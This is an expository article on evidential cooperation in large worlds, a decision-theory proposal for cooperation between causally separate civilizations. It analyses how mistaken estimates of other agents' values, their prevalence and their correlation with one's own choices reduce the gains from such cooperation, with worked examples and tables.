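# How mistakes about other civilizations' values distort cooperation across a multiverse

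## How agents who never meet could cooperate, and what they must guess

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a proposal in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Its proponents hold that agents in parts of the universe that can never interact may still cooperate, each giving some weight to what the others value. An agent who does so gains evidence that similar reasoners elsewhere do the same, and that some of them are therefore promoting the agent's own values. Oesterheld (2017) developed the idea in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, calling it multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR). The Alignment Forum entry *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* uses the newer name.

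The proposal requires a very large universe and a theory of choice on which evidence of this kind is a reason to act. It also requires information about what distant civilizations want. No signal can reach them, so an agent who wants to help them has to guess.

### The donation game

Oesterheld introduces the theory of choice with a simplified version of an experiment that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter ran on his friends and recounts in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). Twenty players receive the same letter, and each must answer C (cooperate) or D (defect) without talking to the others. Answering C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen players, while answering D adds $5 to the player's own payoff. Every player cares only about their own bank balance, and they learn from the letter that the organiser chose them because they think similarly about strange problems like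 this one.

| | All 19 others choose C | All 19 others choose D |
|---|---|---|
| You choose C | $38 | $0 |
| You choose D | $43 | $5 |

A player who chooses D gets $5 more than they otherwise would, whatever the others do. But if all twenty choose D for this reason, each gets only $5 instead of the $38 they could have had.

The case for C begins with an extreme version of the game, in which the other nineteen players are exact copies of you in the same circumstances. If the copies decide deterministically, they cannot decide differently from you, so the only possible results are $38 and $5. If the copies differ a little, perhaps because one has lost a childhood memory and another reads the letter in a different typeface, it would be odd if such details changed anyone's answer. As the differences grow, the link weakens, but your choice is still some evidence of theirs. Hofstadter compares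 the players to two schoolchildren in distant counties who both divide 507 by 13 and get 39, though neither influences the other. He called reasoners superrational when they recognise that they are in this position and count on one another to recognise it. Oesterheld uses the word more loosely, for choosing as if one's choice shows what similar reasoners will choose.

The link between players' choices need not be perfect. Suppose that choosing C rather than D makes each of the other players more likely to choose C by some amount *d*. You can then expect 19 × $2 × *d* more from them, at a cost of $5, so C pays once *d* exceeds 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. The condition is harder to meet with only two players. Oesterheld shows that the benefit to the other player must then exceed the giver's sacrifice divided by *d*. If each player is 80% likely to match the other's choice, *d* is 0.6,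 and the benefit must be more than five thirds of the giver's sacrifice.

A player also can't bend the rule in their own favour. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who would like everyone to follow the policy "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The others have no reason to adopt it. Dennis's reasoning instead resembles each of them looking for an exception for themselves, in which case everybody defects.

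Causal decision theorists reject the argument for C because they think an agent should weigh only what an act causes. A good decision, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, "aims for the good and not just signs of the good". Joyce (2016), in *Causal decision theory*, gives the standard reasoning for a prisoner's dilemma against a twin: your choice does not affect your twin's, so you do better to defect whatever your twin chose. A causal theorist can accept every claim about the players' similarity, and even that a player who picks C should expect to receive $38, but she will add that the same player would have received $43 by picking D.

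No experiment can settle the dispute over causal decision theory, because the two sides disagree about what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. In Newcomb's problem, a highly reliable predictor has already put money in a closed box only if it foresaw that the player would leave a second, smaller prize alone. In a survey by Bourget and Chalmers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of philosophers endorsed the causal answer, which is to take both, and about 20% endorsed taking only the closed box. Oesterheld nevertheless finds the case against causal decision theory much stronger. ECL depends on his being right, or at least possibly right, at least when it involves fully separate regions of the universe.

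Hofstadter had each of twenty friends play a prisoner's dilemma against the other nineteen. Universal cooperation would have paid each player $57, and universal defection $19. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. This is little evidence about which choice was rational, but it shows how differently the members of a hand-picked group can reason. Oesterheld accepts that the conditions for superrationality seldom hold on Earth, partly because people know too much about one another. In one of his examples, a postal worker who has seen years of replies to such games, and now predicts them almost without error, tells you that eighteen of the other nineteen players will defect. Your own choice is then hardly evidence of what they will do. Ignorance of what the others will do therefore helps this kind of cooperation, but the same argument doesn't apply to ignorance of what they want.

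### From twenty players to a multiverse

Oesterheld uses "multiverse" for any physical theory in which a very large number of agents exist, most of them out of reach. A single infinite universe is enough, though parallel universes and the branching worlds of the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics also qualify. Some of these agents presumably think about decisions much as people here do, but they may want different things, because a decision theory is a method for reaching goals and works with almost any goals. For example, an agent who wants less suffering can use the same decision theory as one who wants more art.

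Together, these assumptions recreate the donation game on a larger scale. Oesterheld asks the reader to imagine someone who cares only about reducing suffering, in a world where little suffering remains. She can reduce it a bit further, for a gain of 1 by her values, or build a flourishing society of artists and scientists, which would be worth 100 to agents elsewhere who care about such things. Somewhere else, an agent who cares about art and interesting events faces the reverse choice, in a world already full of interest but also of misery that could easily be relieved. If the two reason alike, each one's decision to help the other's values is evidence that the other is doing the same. The gains from trade are the improvement over a world in which everyone pursues only their own values.

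The correlation with any single distant agent is probably tiny, but the number of agents makes up for it. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents do not correlate with us at all on this question. If a billion others do, and our cooperating makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate, we can expect ten million more cooperators. This only helps if the correlated agents include many with values unlike our own. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, gives reasons to doubt that they do, which a later section discusses.

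A cooperator may receive help from different agents than the ones it helps. *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a plain-language introduction from the Center on Long-Term Risk, advises a cooperator to benefit whichever value system it is best placed to benefit, and to expect that whoever is best placed to benefit its own values will do the same.

### One goal for every cooperator

"Help others when it is cheap" is too vague to act on once several value systems compete for the same resources. Oesterheld's answer is that all cooperators should adopt a single goal, the compromise utility function. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how well it serves some value system. The compromise adds these numbers up across the partners, after multiplying each by a weight:

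u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

Here u₁ to uₙ are the partners' utility functions, and λ₁ to λₙ are the weights given to each. The compromise must meet a modest requirement: if every partner rates one prospect at least as highly as another, the compromise must do so too. By a theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, any compromise utility function that does this is equivalent to a weighted sum.

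Oesterheld argues that an agent should give every cooperator's values the same weight, including its own. He considers two partners in symmetrical positions, each of whom can either take a benefit for its own values or give the other's values a slightly larger one. If both favor their own values, both will sometimes keep the smaller benefit, and over many such choices both will be worse off than if they had weighted the values equally.

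The sum is also convenient for agents who cannot communicate. Many value systems are additive across regions, meaning that the good done in one region does not depend on what happens in another. If all the partners' values are like this, each agent can maximize the compromise in its own region without knowing what the others are doing in theirs. Agents do need to know this if, say, one partner wants a proof of a certain theorem to exist somewhere but places no value on a second proof.

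Choosing the weights is harder. Utility has no natural unit, so multiplying an agent's utility function by 100 leaves its preferences unchanged but makes that agent count a hundred times as much in an unweighted sum. The weights have to correct for these differences in scale and also settle each partner's share, a problem that later work treats formally as one of bargaining. In the case of the suffering reducer, equal weights on a common scale favor the flourishing society by 100 to 1. She should go back to reducing suffering only if the distant art lovers' values deserve less than a hundredth of the weight of her own, and she has to set that weight without ever having met them.

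### Correlation and prediction

Writers often mention ECL together with acausal trade, a wider term for exchange between agents who cannot interact. In the usual account, given in *Acausal trade* on the discussion forum LessWrong, each of two agents predicts what the other wants and does it. Each cooperates because it expects the other to foresee its choice and respond in kind. Oesterheld points out that this reasoning leads to an endless loop, because the first agent must work out what the second will do, which depends on what the second expects of the first. Programs that can read each other's source code can sometimes avoid this loop. Humans cannot read a distant mind in this way, and most discussion of acausal trade is about superintelligent AI systems.

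ECL doesn't require simulating the other party, because one's own decision already serves as the prediction of what similar reasoners will decide. But as CLR's introduction acknowledges, it needs a stronger assumption elsewhere, that one's decision is informative about agents who are not copies and who have different goals. The forum FAQ *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* also distinguishes ECL from acausal trade, though a commenter there doubts that the distinction is sharp. The commenter argues that to be confident the correlation survives one's thinking about it, one has to go through much the same circular reasoning as a trader who predicts the other party's decision. Oesterheld also allows that superrationality may be a special case of acausal trade.

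An agent that trades by predicting its partner needs a model of that particular partner, while an agent cooperating under ECL can manage with a rough picture of what correlated agents value as a group. Neither can observe whether a partner exists. In the LessWrong entry, the trader scales its favours to the probability it assigns to the partner's existence, so an error in that probability makes it give too much or too little.

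### A puzzle with the guessing taken out

Giles's early LessWrong post *Babyeater's dilemma*, named after a fictional alien species, describes a case in which the agent does not have to guess. It imagines a future humanity that has worked out its own utility function and learned, by simulating the development of many alien worlds, that an advanced civilization is equally likely to end up with any one of ten utility functions. Each function has a best strategy, which scores 10 by that function and 1 by each of the other nine. A compromise strategy scores 3 by all ten. If there are ten worlds, one for each utility function, and each pursues its own best strategy, each world scores 10 + 9 × 1 = 19 by its own utility function. If all choose the compromise, each scores 10 × 3 = 30.

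Some commenters doubted that such a good compromise would exist. Anything above 1.9 per world would still beat going alone, but a civilization that wants as many paperclips as possible and one that wants as few as possible have nothing to offer each other. Another commenter doubted that alien minds would resemble human ones closely enough for a choice here to be evidence of a choice there. This matters because humanity scores 12 + 2*m* if it compromises and *m* of the nine other worlds do too. At least four must join in for humanity to score more than the 19 it would get if every world went alone.

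### The four guesses

Giles's humanity learns from the simulations which value systems exist and how common they are. Giles also assumes that all ten civilizations care about far-away worlds, so what humanity does at home matters to the rest. Real agents would have to estimate all of this, as well as whether the others cooperate.

An agent must guess which values exist. Oesterheld does not ask for a complete description, since people help one another without being able to describe even their own values in detail. But the agent will give no weight to a value system it never thinks of, and it may give some weight to an imagined one that nobody holds.

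An agent must guess how common each value system is among correlated agents. CLR's introduction proposes weighting each value system by its prevalence within the compromise, which can differ greatly from its share of all the minds in the universe. A view that most civilizations hold but almost no superrational reasoners share should therefore count for little.

An agent must guess **whether its actions can affect what the other agents value**. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, who are keen students of decision theory and care only about other Namuhs. Their bodies could not exist under our laws of physics, and they do not care about simulated Namuhs. We can therefore do nothing for them, however closely their reasoning matches ours. Nor can we do anything for distant agents who care only about their own neighbourhood.

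An agent must also guess whether the holders of those values cooperate. Oesterheld argues that it may exclude those who do not, because every cooperator knows that this rule will never exclude it, so no cooperator has a reason to exclude others in return. He warns against any narrower test. Inhabitants of a simple universe who see no reason to believe in other worlds, but who cooperate superrationally among themselves, should still receive help, even though they will never knowingly send any.

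A partner meets four conditions: it is correlated with the agent, has different values, cooperates, and has values the agent can affect. Only partners belong in the weighted sum. An agent can misjudge any one of these conditions while judging the other three correctly. The following sections cover these errors one at a time, starting with the effects of a wrong weight.

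## What a wrong estimate of others' values costs

To set a weight for the distant art lovers, the suffering reducer has to know how her guesses about them affect her decision. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) models such decisions with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on one another. The model shows where each guess enters the decision and, with some further arithmetic, how much harm a wrong guess does and to whom.

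### Types, beliefs and benefits

Treutlein treats each causally separate universe as one player, inhabited by a civilization that can take part in ECL. Each of the *n* players has a type, which specifies what the civilization values and what it can do for its own and other types' values. Players know their own type but not anyone else's. A player of type t assigns probability p(t′|t) to any other player being of type t′. If t is the suffering reducers and t′ the art lovers, p(t′|t) is the fraction of other players that a suffering reducer expects to be art lovers.

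A strategy, α, tells players of each type what to do. As before, utilities are additive across universes. Let u(t′, t; α) be the value that one player of type t′ produces for the values of type t by following α. The expected utility of the strategy for a player of type t is then

EU(t; α) = u(t, t; α) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′|t) u(t′, t; α)

where Σ means adding up over all types t′, including t itself. The first term is what the player achieves for its own values at home. The second is what it expects from the other n − 1 players. In a very large universe the second term swamps the first:

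EU(t; α) ≈ (n − 1) × Σ p(t′|t) u(t′, t; α)

Whether a compromise looks attractive therefore depends almost entirely on beliefs about players one will never observe. Let α be the compromise and β the default in which everyone pursues only their own values. For large n, the compromise benefits type t if

Σ p(t′|t) [u(t′, t; α) − u(t′, t; β)] ≥ p(t|t) [u(t, t; β) − u(t, t; α)]

where the sum now leaves out t itself. The left side is what type t expects to gain when other types begin to help it. The right side is what it expects to lose when players of its own type divert resources to others. An agent's own sacrifice is a negligible part of this cost. If its decision is evidence about others of its type, it has to count their sacrifices too.

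In one of Treutlein's examples, a player can cooperate by producing 2 units of value for each of two types, or produce 3 units for its own type and nothing for the other. The types are equally likely, and players of the same type choose alike. With one other player, the selfish option is better even if the two types' choices match perfectly, because it yields an expected 4.5 units for the player's own type, compared with 4 from cooperation. With ten others and the same perfect match, cooperation is better, yielding 22 units compared with 18. In a very large universe, a type gains 2 units from each cooperator of the other type and loses 1 unit from each cooperator of its own, so cooperation is better unless the player's own type makes up more than two thirds of the players.

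All four guesses described earlier fit into this formula. Which values exist and how common they are determine p, while u depends on whether an agent can affect them. Treutlein also works out a version that divides each type into cooperators and non-cooperators, and finds that it adds nothing essential. Doubting that the holders of some values cooperate has the same effect as thinking them rarer. In a large enough universe, the total number of non-cooperators is irrelevant, but it matters if they are more common among some types than others. Because the formula multiplies p by u, halving one's estimate of how common a type is has the same effect as halving one's estimate of what each of its members can contribute.

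The approximation for large n does not hold if there are nearly as many value systems as players, because the expected number of players of any given type then stays small however large the universe is. A player's actions at home then matter again, much as they do in a game with few players. Treutlein leaves open whether real value systems fall into a small number of clusters or are nearly all different.

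### Why everyone needs the same weights

An outcome is Pareto optimal if no change could benefit one party without harming another. Treutlein proves that, with additive utilities, players reach such an outcome if they all maximize the same positively weighted sum of utility functions. If two players use different weights and their options vary smoothly, the outcome is not Pareto optimal.

The reason is that players with different weights exchange one kind of value for another at different rates. In an example that Treutlein adapts from Stuart Armstrong, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's utility is the total that the two of them spend on her values. Bob's utility has diminishing returns. He gets √(2y) from each player who spends y units on his values. If both spend everything on their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. Treutlein favors a compromise in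 which each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's values, although Alice has twice his resources. This raises Alice's utility to about 11.3 and Bob's to about 3.85.

Suppose that both players treat a unit of Bob's utility as worth 2 of Alice's. Each spends 2 units on Bob, which gives Alice 11 and Bob 4. If each instead slightly favors their own side, with Alice using a rate of 1.5 and Bob a rate of 2.5, she spends 1.125 units on him and he spends 3.125 on himself. Alice then gets only 10.75 while Bob still gets 4, so she loses a quarter of a unit without any gain to him.

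Treutlein believes that agents have some leeway when their options do not vary smoothly, because slightly different weights can then lead to the same choice. The theorem also does not specify what the weights should be. Any positive weights give a Pareto-optimal outcome if everyone uses them, even weights based on a gross misjudgment of what others want.

### How the loss grows with the error

Treutlein lists as an open question how much agents lose when they use different models of the multiverse. The calculation below is this reference's own illustration. It assumes some method of weighting value systems; a later section compares the candidates. The method gives the true weights w₁, w₂, … when applied to correct information, and the estimated weights v₁, v₂, … when applied to the agent's guesses. Each set adds up to 1. The agent has one unit of resources and spends xᵢ on value system i,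 which produces f(xᵢ) for that system. The agent maximizes Σ vᵢ f(xᵢ) but actually achieves Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ).

With square-root returns, f(x) = √x, so quadrupling the resources doubles the value. The agent spends until the last bit of resources adds the same estimated value everywhere, which means that vᵢ/√xᵢ is equal for all the value systems. It therefore spends in proportion to vᵢ², and achieves

Σ wᵢvᵢ / √(Σ vᵢ²)

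With correct weights it would have achieved √(Σ wᵢ²). Dividing what it actually achieved by this amount gives the cosine of the angle between w and v, pictured as arrows. If the arrows point in the same direction, the cosine is 1 and nothing is lost.

With logarithmic returns, f(x) = ln x, so each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. The agent spends in proportion to vᵢ itself, and its loss is

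Σ wᵢ ln(wᵢ/vᵢ)

This quantity is the relative entropy of w from v, a standard measure in information theory of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, given here in nats. A loss of L nats is equivalent to multiplying the agent's resources by e^(−L), so a small loss in nats is close to the fraction of resources wasted.

The table shows the results for two value systems whose true weights are equal, w = (0.5, 0.5). The percentages in brackets give the cut in resources that would have done the same damage.

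| Estimated weights v | Loss with square-root returns | Loss with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 2% of value (4% of resources) | 0.020 nats (2% of resources) |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 14% of value (26% of resources) | 0.223 nats (20% of resources) |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 29% of value (49% of resources) | 1.614 nats (80% of resources) |

Small errors do little harm because, near the best division of resources, the last unit does almost equal good wherever it goes. Doubling a small error roughly quadruples the loss. With square-root returns, the number of value systems doesn't affect the loss. If a hundred systems deserve equal weight and the estimates are typically off by 20%, the loss is still about 2%.

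Leaving a system out is more serious. With square-root returns, an agent who overlooks one of ten equally weighted systems loses about 5% of the total value. With purely logarithmic returns the loss is infinite, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Real losses would be finite if a neglected value system still got something by chance, and in Treutlein's logarithmic example utility cannot fall below zero. Even so, omission is the most serious mistake when returns diminish steeply. The opposite mistake is to include a phantom partner, one that corresponds to no real agent. Giving one phantom the same weight as each of ten real systems wastes an eleventh of the resources under either kind of returns.

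If returns are instead linear, with f(x) = x, every unit of resources does as much good as the last, so the agent spends everything on the system with the highest estimated weight. Suppose the true weights are 0.51 and 0.49, and the agent swaps them. This small error leaves the first value system with nothing when it should have received everything, but the weighted sum only falls from 0.51 to 0.49. In general, if no estimate is off by more than ε, the sum falls by at most 2ε, because the agent can only misrank systems whose true weights differ by at most 2ε.

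Errors also matter less when opportunities are very unequal. For example, only a very large misjudgment of the weights would reverse the suffering reducer's 100-to-1 choice.

Linear returns can cause problems even for an agent with perfect information. Oesterheld imagines three people sharing two strawberry cakes and four vanilla cakes. The first likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry and owns one cake of each kind. The second likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla and owns three vanilla cakes. The third likes both equally and owns one strawberry cake. All three would be better off if the first had one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, the second had one strawberry, and the third had two vanilla. But maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities won't reliably produce this division, whatever the weights. Unless there is an exact tie, all the cake of each flavor goes to the person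 whose weighted utility from it is highest, so at least one person gets nothing. If there is a tie, the sum doesn't determine how to divide the cake.

### Help that misses its target

An agent can give a value system the right weight and still misunderstand what its holders want. Oesterheld discusses the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that human values are fragile, meaning that leaving out one apparently minor part can ruin the result. In Yudkowsky's example, a mind with every human value except boredom might replay a single excellent experience forever. If alien values are equally fragile, well-meant help could be almost worthless to its recipients.

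Oesterheld doubts that values are quite so fragile. He would still much prefer the repetitive world to one full of suffering, though he admits that this may reflect his own priorities. He also points out that cooperators have an easier task than someone trying to give an AI system the values of one particular species, because they need only benefit enough superrational agents, no matter which.

The distribution of values determines how much easier this makes the task. If evolved values fill a continuous region, a slightly wrong guess benefits somebody else, but if they form small, widely separated clusters, it matches nobody's values. Oesterheld suggests that the gaps between clusters on Earth are partly accidents of history. For example, the Bible could have prescribed fasting during Ramadan, and in a large enough multiverse something like this happened somewhere. Even if values do fill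 a continuous region, guesses outside it help no one.

In the weighted sum, partly ineffective help for a value system has the same effect as a lower true weight for that system. Suppose two systems deserve equal weight, but the agent understands the second so poorly that its efforts there produce only half the intended value. With square-root returns, it should spend a fifth of its resources on the second system instead of half. If it doesn't notice the problem and splits its resources equally, it achieves about 5% less than it would with the better split, given the same poor understanding. Oesterheld argues that when an agent knows the limits of its understanding, a value system whose content is very uncertain will have little influence on its decisions, even with a high weight.

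### Why the errors need not cancel out

Having many agents make estimates doesn't ensure that their mistakes average out, because the similarity that ECL relies on extends to mistakes. If the suffering reducer undervalues the art lovers because she finds an argument about evolution convincing, agents who reason like her will tend to find it convincing too and make the same mistake.

Even independent errors would cancel only in part. Suppose half the agents spend too much on one value system and the other half spend too much on a second. The two systems end up equal overall, but if returns diminish, each agent has still wasted resources in its own universe, and an opposite mistake in another universe doesn't recover them. Such errors cancel completely only if returns are linear.

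It also matters whom the errors favor. Take two equally common types, A and B, with square-root returns and true weights of 0.5 each. The next table shows how much value is produced per agent for each type, by that type's own standards. Treutlein's square-root example has the same starting points, 0.5 without trade and 0.707 with it.

| | Type A's values | Type B's values |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pursues only their own values | 0.50 | 0.50 |
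| Everyone uses the true weights | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Everyone gives A 0.8 and B 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Each type gives itself 0.8 and the other 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

In each of the last two rows, every agent makes an error of the same size, and the weighted sum falls by 14%. But when everyone overrates A, A receives a windfall and B ends up with less than half of what it would have had without cooperation. Even agents who hold B can make this mistake, for instance if they underestimate how common they are among cooperators. Once the shared estimate of B's weight drops below about 0.37, they would be better off without the compromise, and they may never observe anything that reveals this.

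When each type favors itself, both types do worse than they would under the true weights, but better than they would alone. This outcome is not Pareto optimal, because all the agents could gain by moving to equal weights. The outcome in which everyone overrates A is Pareto optimal, because everyone maximizes the same sum and no change could help B without hurting A. Agreeing on the weights therefore prevents the kind of waste Alice suffered, but it doesn't protect a value system that everyone has misjudged.

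This complicates any advice that cooperators should agree no matter what. Self-favoring errors are partly self-correcting because each agent loses by them and so has a reason to look for them, whereas an agent whose values gain from a shared error has no such reason. But self-favoring errors are also easy to make, especially for an agent that overestimates how common its own type is, which the next section discusses.

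### When agents start from different beliefs

To find out whether a compromise benefits the art lovers, the suffering reducer needs to know both what they value and how common they think suffering reducers are. If they think there are almost none, they expect almost nothing from her type's cooperation and have little reason to offer anything in return, even if she is certain that her type is common.

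Treutlein's model handles this by assuming a common prior. All players start with the same probability distribution over types, and their beliefs differ only because each has learned its own type. The suffering reducer can then work out what an art lover believes by updating the shared distribution on being an art lover. Treutlein calls this assumption unrealistic for ECL, at least among humans, and warns that dropping it could shrink the gains from trade further or "completely break the analysis". He lists how to assign beliefs to others without a common prior as an open problem.

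Game theorists can model players who disagree. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), which studies games between players who are unsure how altruistic the other is, calls the common prior a strong assumption because it requires everyone to hold the same, correct distribution. It instead uses a weaker equilibrium in which each player only has to choose well by their own beliefs, even if those are wrong. This does not solve the problem for ECL. Choosing well in that sense means treating the other player's choice as independent of one's own, and Treutlein shows that players who do this in his additive model pursue only their own values.

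*Servant of Many Masters* (2017) considers one machine that acts for two people with different beliefs and goals. Harsanyi's weighted sum, which uses fixed weights, can describe every Pareto-optimal policy if the two people have the same beliefs, but not all of them if their beliefs differ. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) explains that in that case the machine must give more and more priority to whichever person better predicted what it observes.

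People who disagree about what will happen can both expect to gain from a bet. Suppose one person is 90% sure it will rain tomorrow, another is 90% sure it will be sunny, and a machine can spend a day working for either of them. If the machine will work for the first person if it rains and the second if it doesn't, each thinks they have a 90% chance of getting the day's work. A coin toss would give each only a 50% chance.

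A similar bet between civilizations would be hard to settle. The machine in these papers keeps receiving observations that bear on who was right, but a civilization can never observe how common distant art lovers are. It can only gather indirect evidence, such as evidence about how evolution shapes values. Treutlein avoids the issue by modeling ECL as a single decision that agents do not later revise. This is reasonable if agents can commit to the decision, or if they never learn enough to change their assessment much, but their initial disagreements remain.

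Oesterheld thinks it unlikely that all cooperators will settle on the same plan, because they know different things about the multiverse and about one another's values. A plan that is perfect if everyone follows it can be disastrous if some do not. Additive values limit the damage, but agents still lose gains by using different weights.

### Whether there is a correct correlation to estimate

There are true weights only if the weights depend on facts, known or unknown. Those facts would include how strongly other agents' decisions correlate with one's own, but it is not clear that there is a fact about that.

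If you believe in such a correlation, you hold two conditional beliefs, for example that the art lovers will probably cooperate if you do and probably won't if you don't. You make only one of these choices, so you never test your belief about the other. By contrast, anyone who relies on false beliefs about physics or arithmetic will eventually make wrong predictions. Two agents could be equally good at predicting everything that happens and still disagree about what would have followed from a choice neither made.

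Civilizations can lose from a wrong estimate of others' values without finding out. Suppose Alice is considering whether to commit to a generous policy. She concludes from what she knows of minds like Bob's that he would exploit it, so she decides against it. Bob, relying on different experience, is sure that he would have matched her generosity. They fail to cooperate. Because Alice never made the commitment, neither prediction is tested, and they could repeat the same failure indefinitely.

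So two agents with the same evidence about which civilizations exist might still weight them differently in the weighted sum, because they see different correlations. They would lose gains from trade, just as Alice and Bob did in the resource example. But neither could be called mistaken, because there would be no true w to compare their weights with.

Treutlein describes a related difficulty, similar to the loop in which acausal traders try to predict each other. An agent cannot settle what others would do in response to each of its options before it makes any choices, because forming those beliefs already involves making choices. Treutlein notes that Max Daniel, commenting on a draft, connected this problem with his own doubts that ECL has practical implications for humans.

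The disagreements about correlation may be small. If only a few methods predict complicated reasoners' behavior well, capable agents everywhere may discover those methods and reach similar views. Two people who disagree could also test their methods on questions with checkable answers and adopt the one with the better record, but they would have to trust that it also works for choices that nobody makes. Civilizations that cannot communicate would have to arrive at the same method independently.

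## Assuming that partners resemble oneself

An agent deciding whether to take part in ECL has direct knowledge of only one such reasoner, itself. It can soundly infer something about the others from its own case, but it is projecting if it assumes more resemblance than its evidence supports. It may overestimate how many others share its values, or misread what the rest want because it imagines itself in their place. It may also assume that the others face its own situation, with the same knowledge, opportunities and temptations.

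### What one's own case can show

In *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), Ross, Greene and House asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board. Both those who agreed and those who refused expected most other students to choose as they had. Later researchers found the same pattern in more than a hundred studies. This looks like a plain bias, since the two groups' estimates cannot both be right.

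The psychologist Robyn Dawes replied in 1989 that both groups might still be reasoning well. They have different evidence, because each student knows at least one person's answer, their own. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, explain Dawes's calculation with an urn of 100 chips, some blue and some red. Every mix is equally likely, from no blue chips to 100, so the chance of drawing a blue chip is one half. Suppose you draw one chip and it is blue. That rules out the all-red urn and raises the probability of the bluer mixes. For example, the probability that exactly 80 of the chips are blue rises from about 1% to 1.6%. If you average over all the mixes with their new probabilities, you should expect two thirds of the chips to be blue. For a large urn and *k* blue chips in *n* draws, the expected share is

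(k + 1) / (n + 2)

An agent's own values are like the first chip. If it knows nothing else and sorts all other agents into those who share its values and those who don't, it should expect two thirds to share them. Dawes (1999) later defended the inference by pointing out that correlation is symmetric. Common attitudes are more likely to turn up in any one person, so finding an attitude in one person, even oneself, is evidence that it is common. Some everyday guesses come close to his figures. Data Colada, a blog on behavioral research, reports that shoppers who had bought detergent guessed that 69% of others had bought it too, while those who hadn't guessed 29%.

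The two-thirds figure holds only when there are two categories. If there are ten value systems and every way of dividing the population among them is equally likely, the same reasoning gives the agent's own system an expected share of 2/11, or about 18%, and each of the others 1/11. The agent's own values then count twice as much as those of any other system, but the other nine systems together have an expected share of about 82%.

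People should also give their own case less weight as they learn about others, but Krueger and Clement found that they don't. They described the sandwich-board experiment to 222 students and asked how many participants had complied. The students then heard about one, three and finally twenty randomly chosen participants, all of whom had agreed to wear the board. At first, students who would have worn it gave estimates about 20 percentage points higher than those who would not. This was not a sign of bias, since Dawes's formula allows a gap of 33 points between people who know only their own answer. After twenty unanimous answers, the formula allows a gap of only about 4 points, but the students' estimates remained as far apart as before.

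In another experiment, Krueger and Clement asked 122 students whether they agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality test and how many adults they thought would agree. They warned some students about the bias, showed others the correct figure after every estimate, and did both for a third group. None of this reliably reduced the overestimates. The students seem to have treated their own answers as a special kind of evidence.

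Humans thinking about distant civilizations can draw on more than their own values, because they know of many value systems on Earth. These share a biology and much of their history, however, so they amount to fewer independent samples than their number suggests. A commenter on the forum post *Acausal normalcy* concludes that one's own values are one sample among countless others and should affect one's actions under ECL only slightly. This is good advice, but the experiments suggest that people will find it hard to follow.

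The experiments may not carry over fully to ECL, because they asked people about other people. Krueger and a colleague found earlier that people project too much onto the general population and their own gender, but not onto the other gender. Aliens may seem so foreign that we don't project onto them either. But ECL selects partners who reason as we do, and that may be enough to make them feel like members of our own group. It is also possible that our decisions correlate mainly with agents who share our values, in which case a high estimate of our partners' similarity to us would be correct. A later section examines that claim.

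### How a belief in one's own popularity reduces trade

Treutlein works out what happens when each of two types expects to be in the majority. Both types have the same resources, and an agent of either type thinks that any other agent shares its type with probability *p*. They settle on the Nash bargaining solution, a standard method of dividing the gains from an agreement. Since their positions are symmetrical, this amounts to maximizing the sum of the two types' expected utilities. With square-root returns, each agent gives the other type this fraction of its resources:

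(1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

With logarithmic returns, the fraction is 1 − p. The table applies Treutlein's formulas to several values of *p*. Gains are relative to what each type expects if everyone pursues only their own values. The logarithmic columns assume that each agent has a billion units of resources.

| Probability *p* that another agent shares one's type | Given to the other type, square-root returns | Expected gain, square-root returns | Given to the other type, logarithmic returns | Expected gain, logarithmic returns |
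|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
| 2/3 | 20% | 12% | 33% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 6% | 3% | 20% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 0.6% | 10% | 9% |

The square-root gains fall so quickly because of what Stuart Armstrong called a "double decrease". If you think the other type is rare, you expect help from fewer agents, and you expect each of them to give less because they think your type is rare and expect little in return. Once *p* is high, halving the probability you assign to the other type cuts the expected gain to roughly a quarter.

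With logarithmic returns, the gains shrink more slowly. The first units spent on a neglected value system do so much good that it is worth giving something even to a type you think is rare. Trade stops only when the other type's share would be less than one unit, where logarithmic utility is zero. Treutlein connects this case with Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", in which each party benefits far more from trading at all than from getting a larger share of the gains.

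The agents in Treutlein's examples aren't making a mistake. Agents of two different types can each reasonably assign an 80% probability to another agent sharing their type, even though the two types can't both make up 80% of all agents. Suppose everyone initially believes that one of the two types makes up about 89% of all agents, and that either type is equally likely to be the common one. Each agent's own type is then evidence that this type is the common one, and the probability that another agent shares it comes to 80%. The expected gain of 3% is a fair estimate given what the agents know.

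Now suppose that nothing justifies the 80%. Types A and B, from the earlier example with square-root returns, are equally common, but each believes through projection that it makes up 80% of the population. Each therefore gives itself a weight of 0.8, spends only about 6% of its resources on the other, and expects to gain 3%. Because the other type is actually half the population, each receives more help than it expected and gains 21%. With correct beliefs, both would have gained 41%.

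Projection does much less harm here if returns are logarithmic. With a billion units each, the two types give each other 20% of their resources and expect to gain 22%. They actually gain 91%, nearly as much as the 93% they would gain with correct beliefs.

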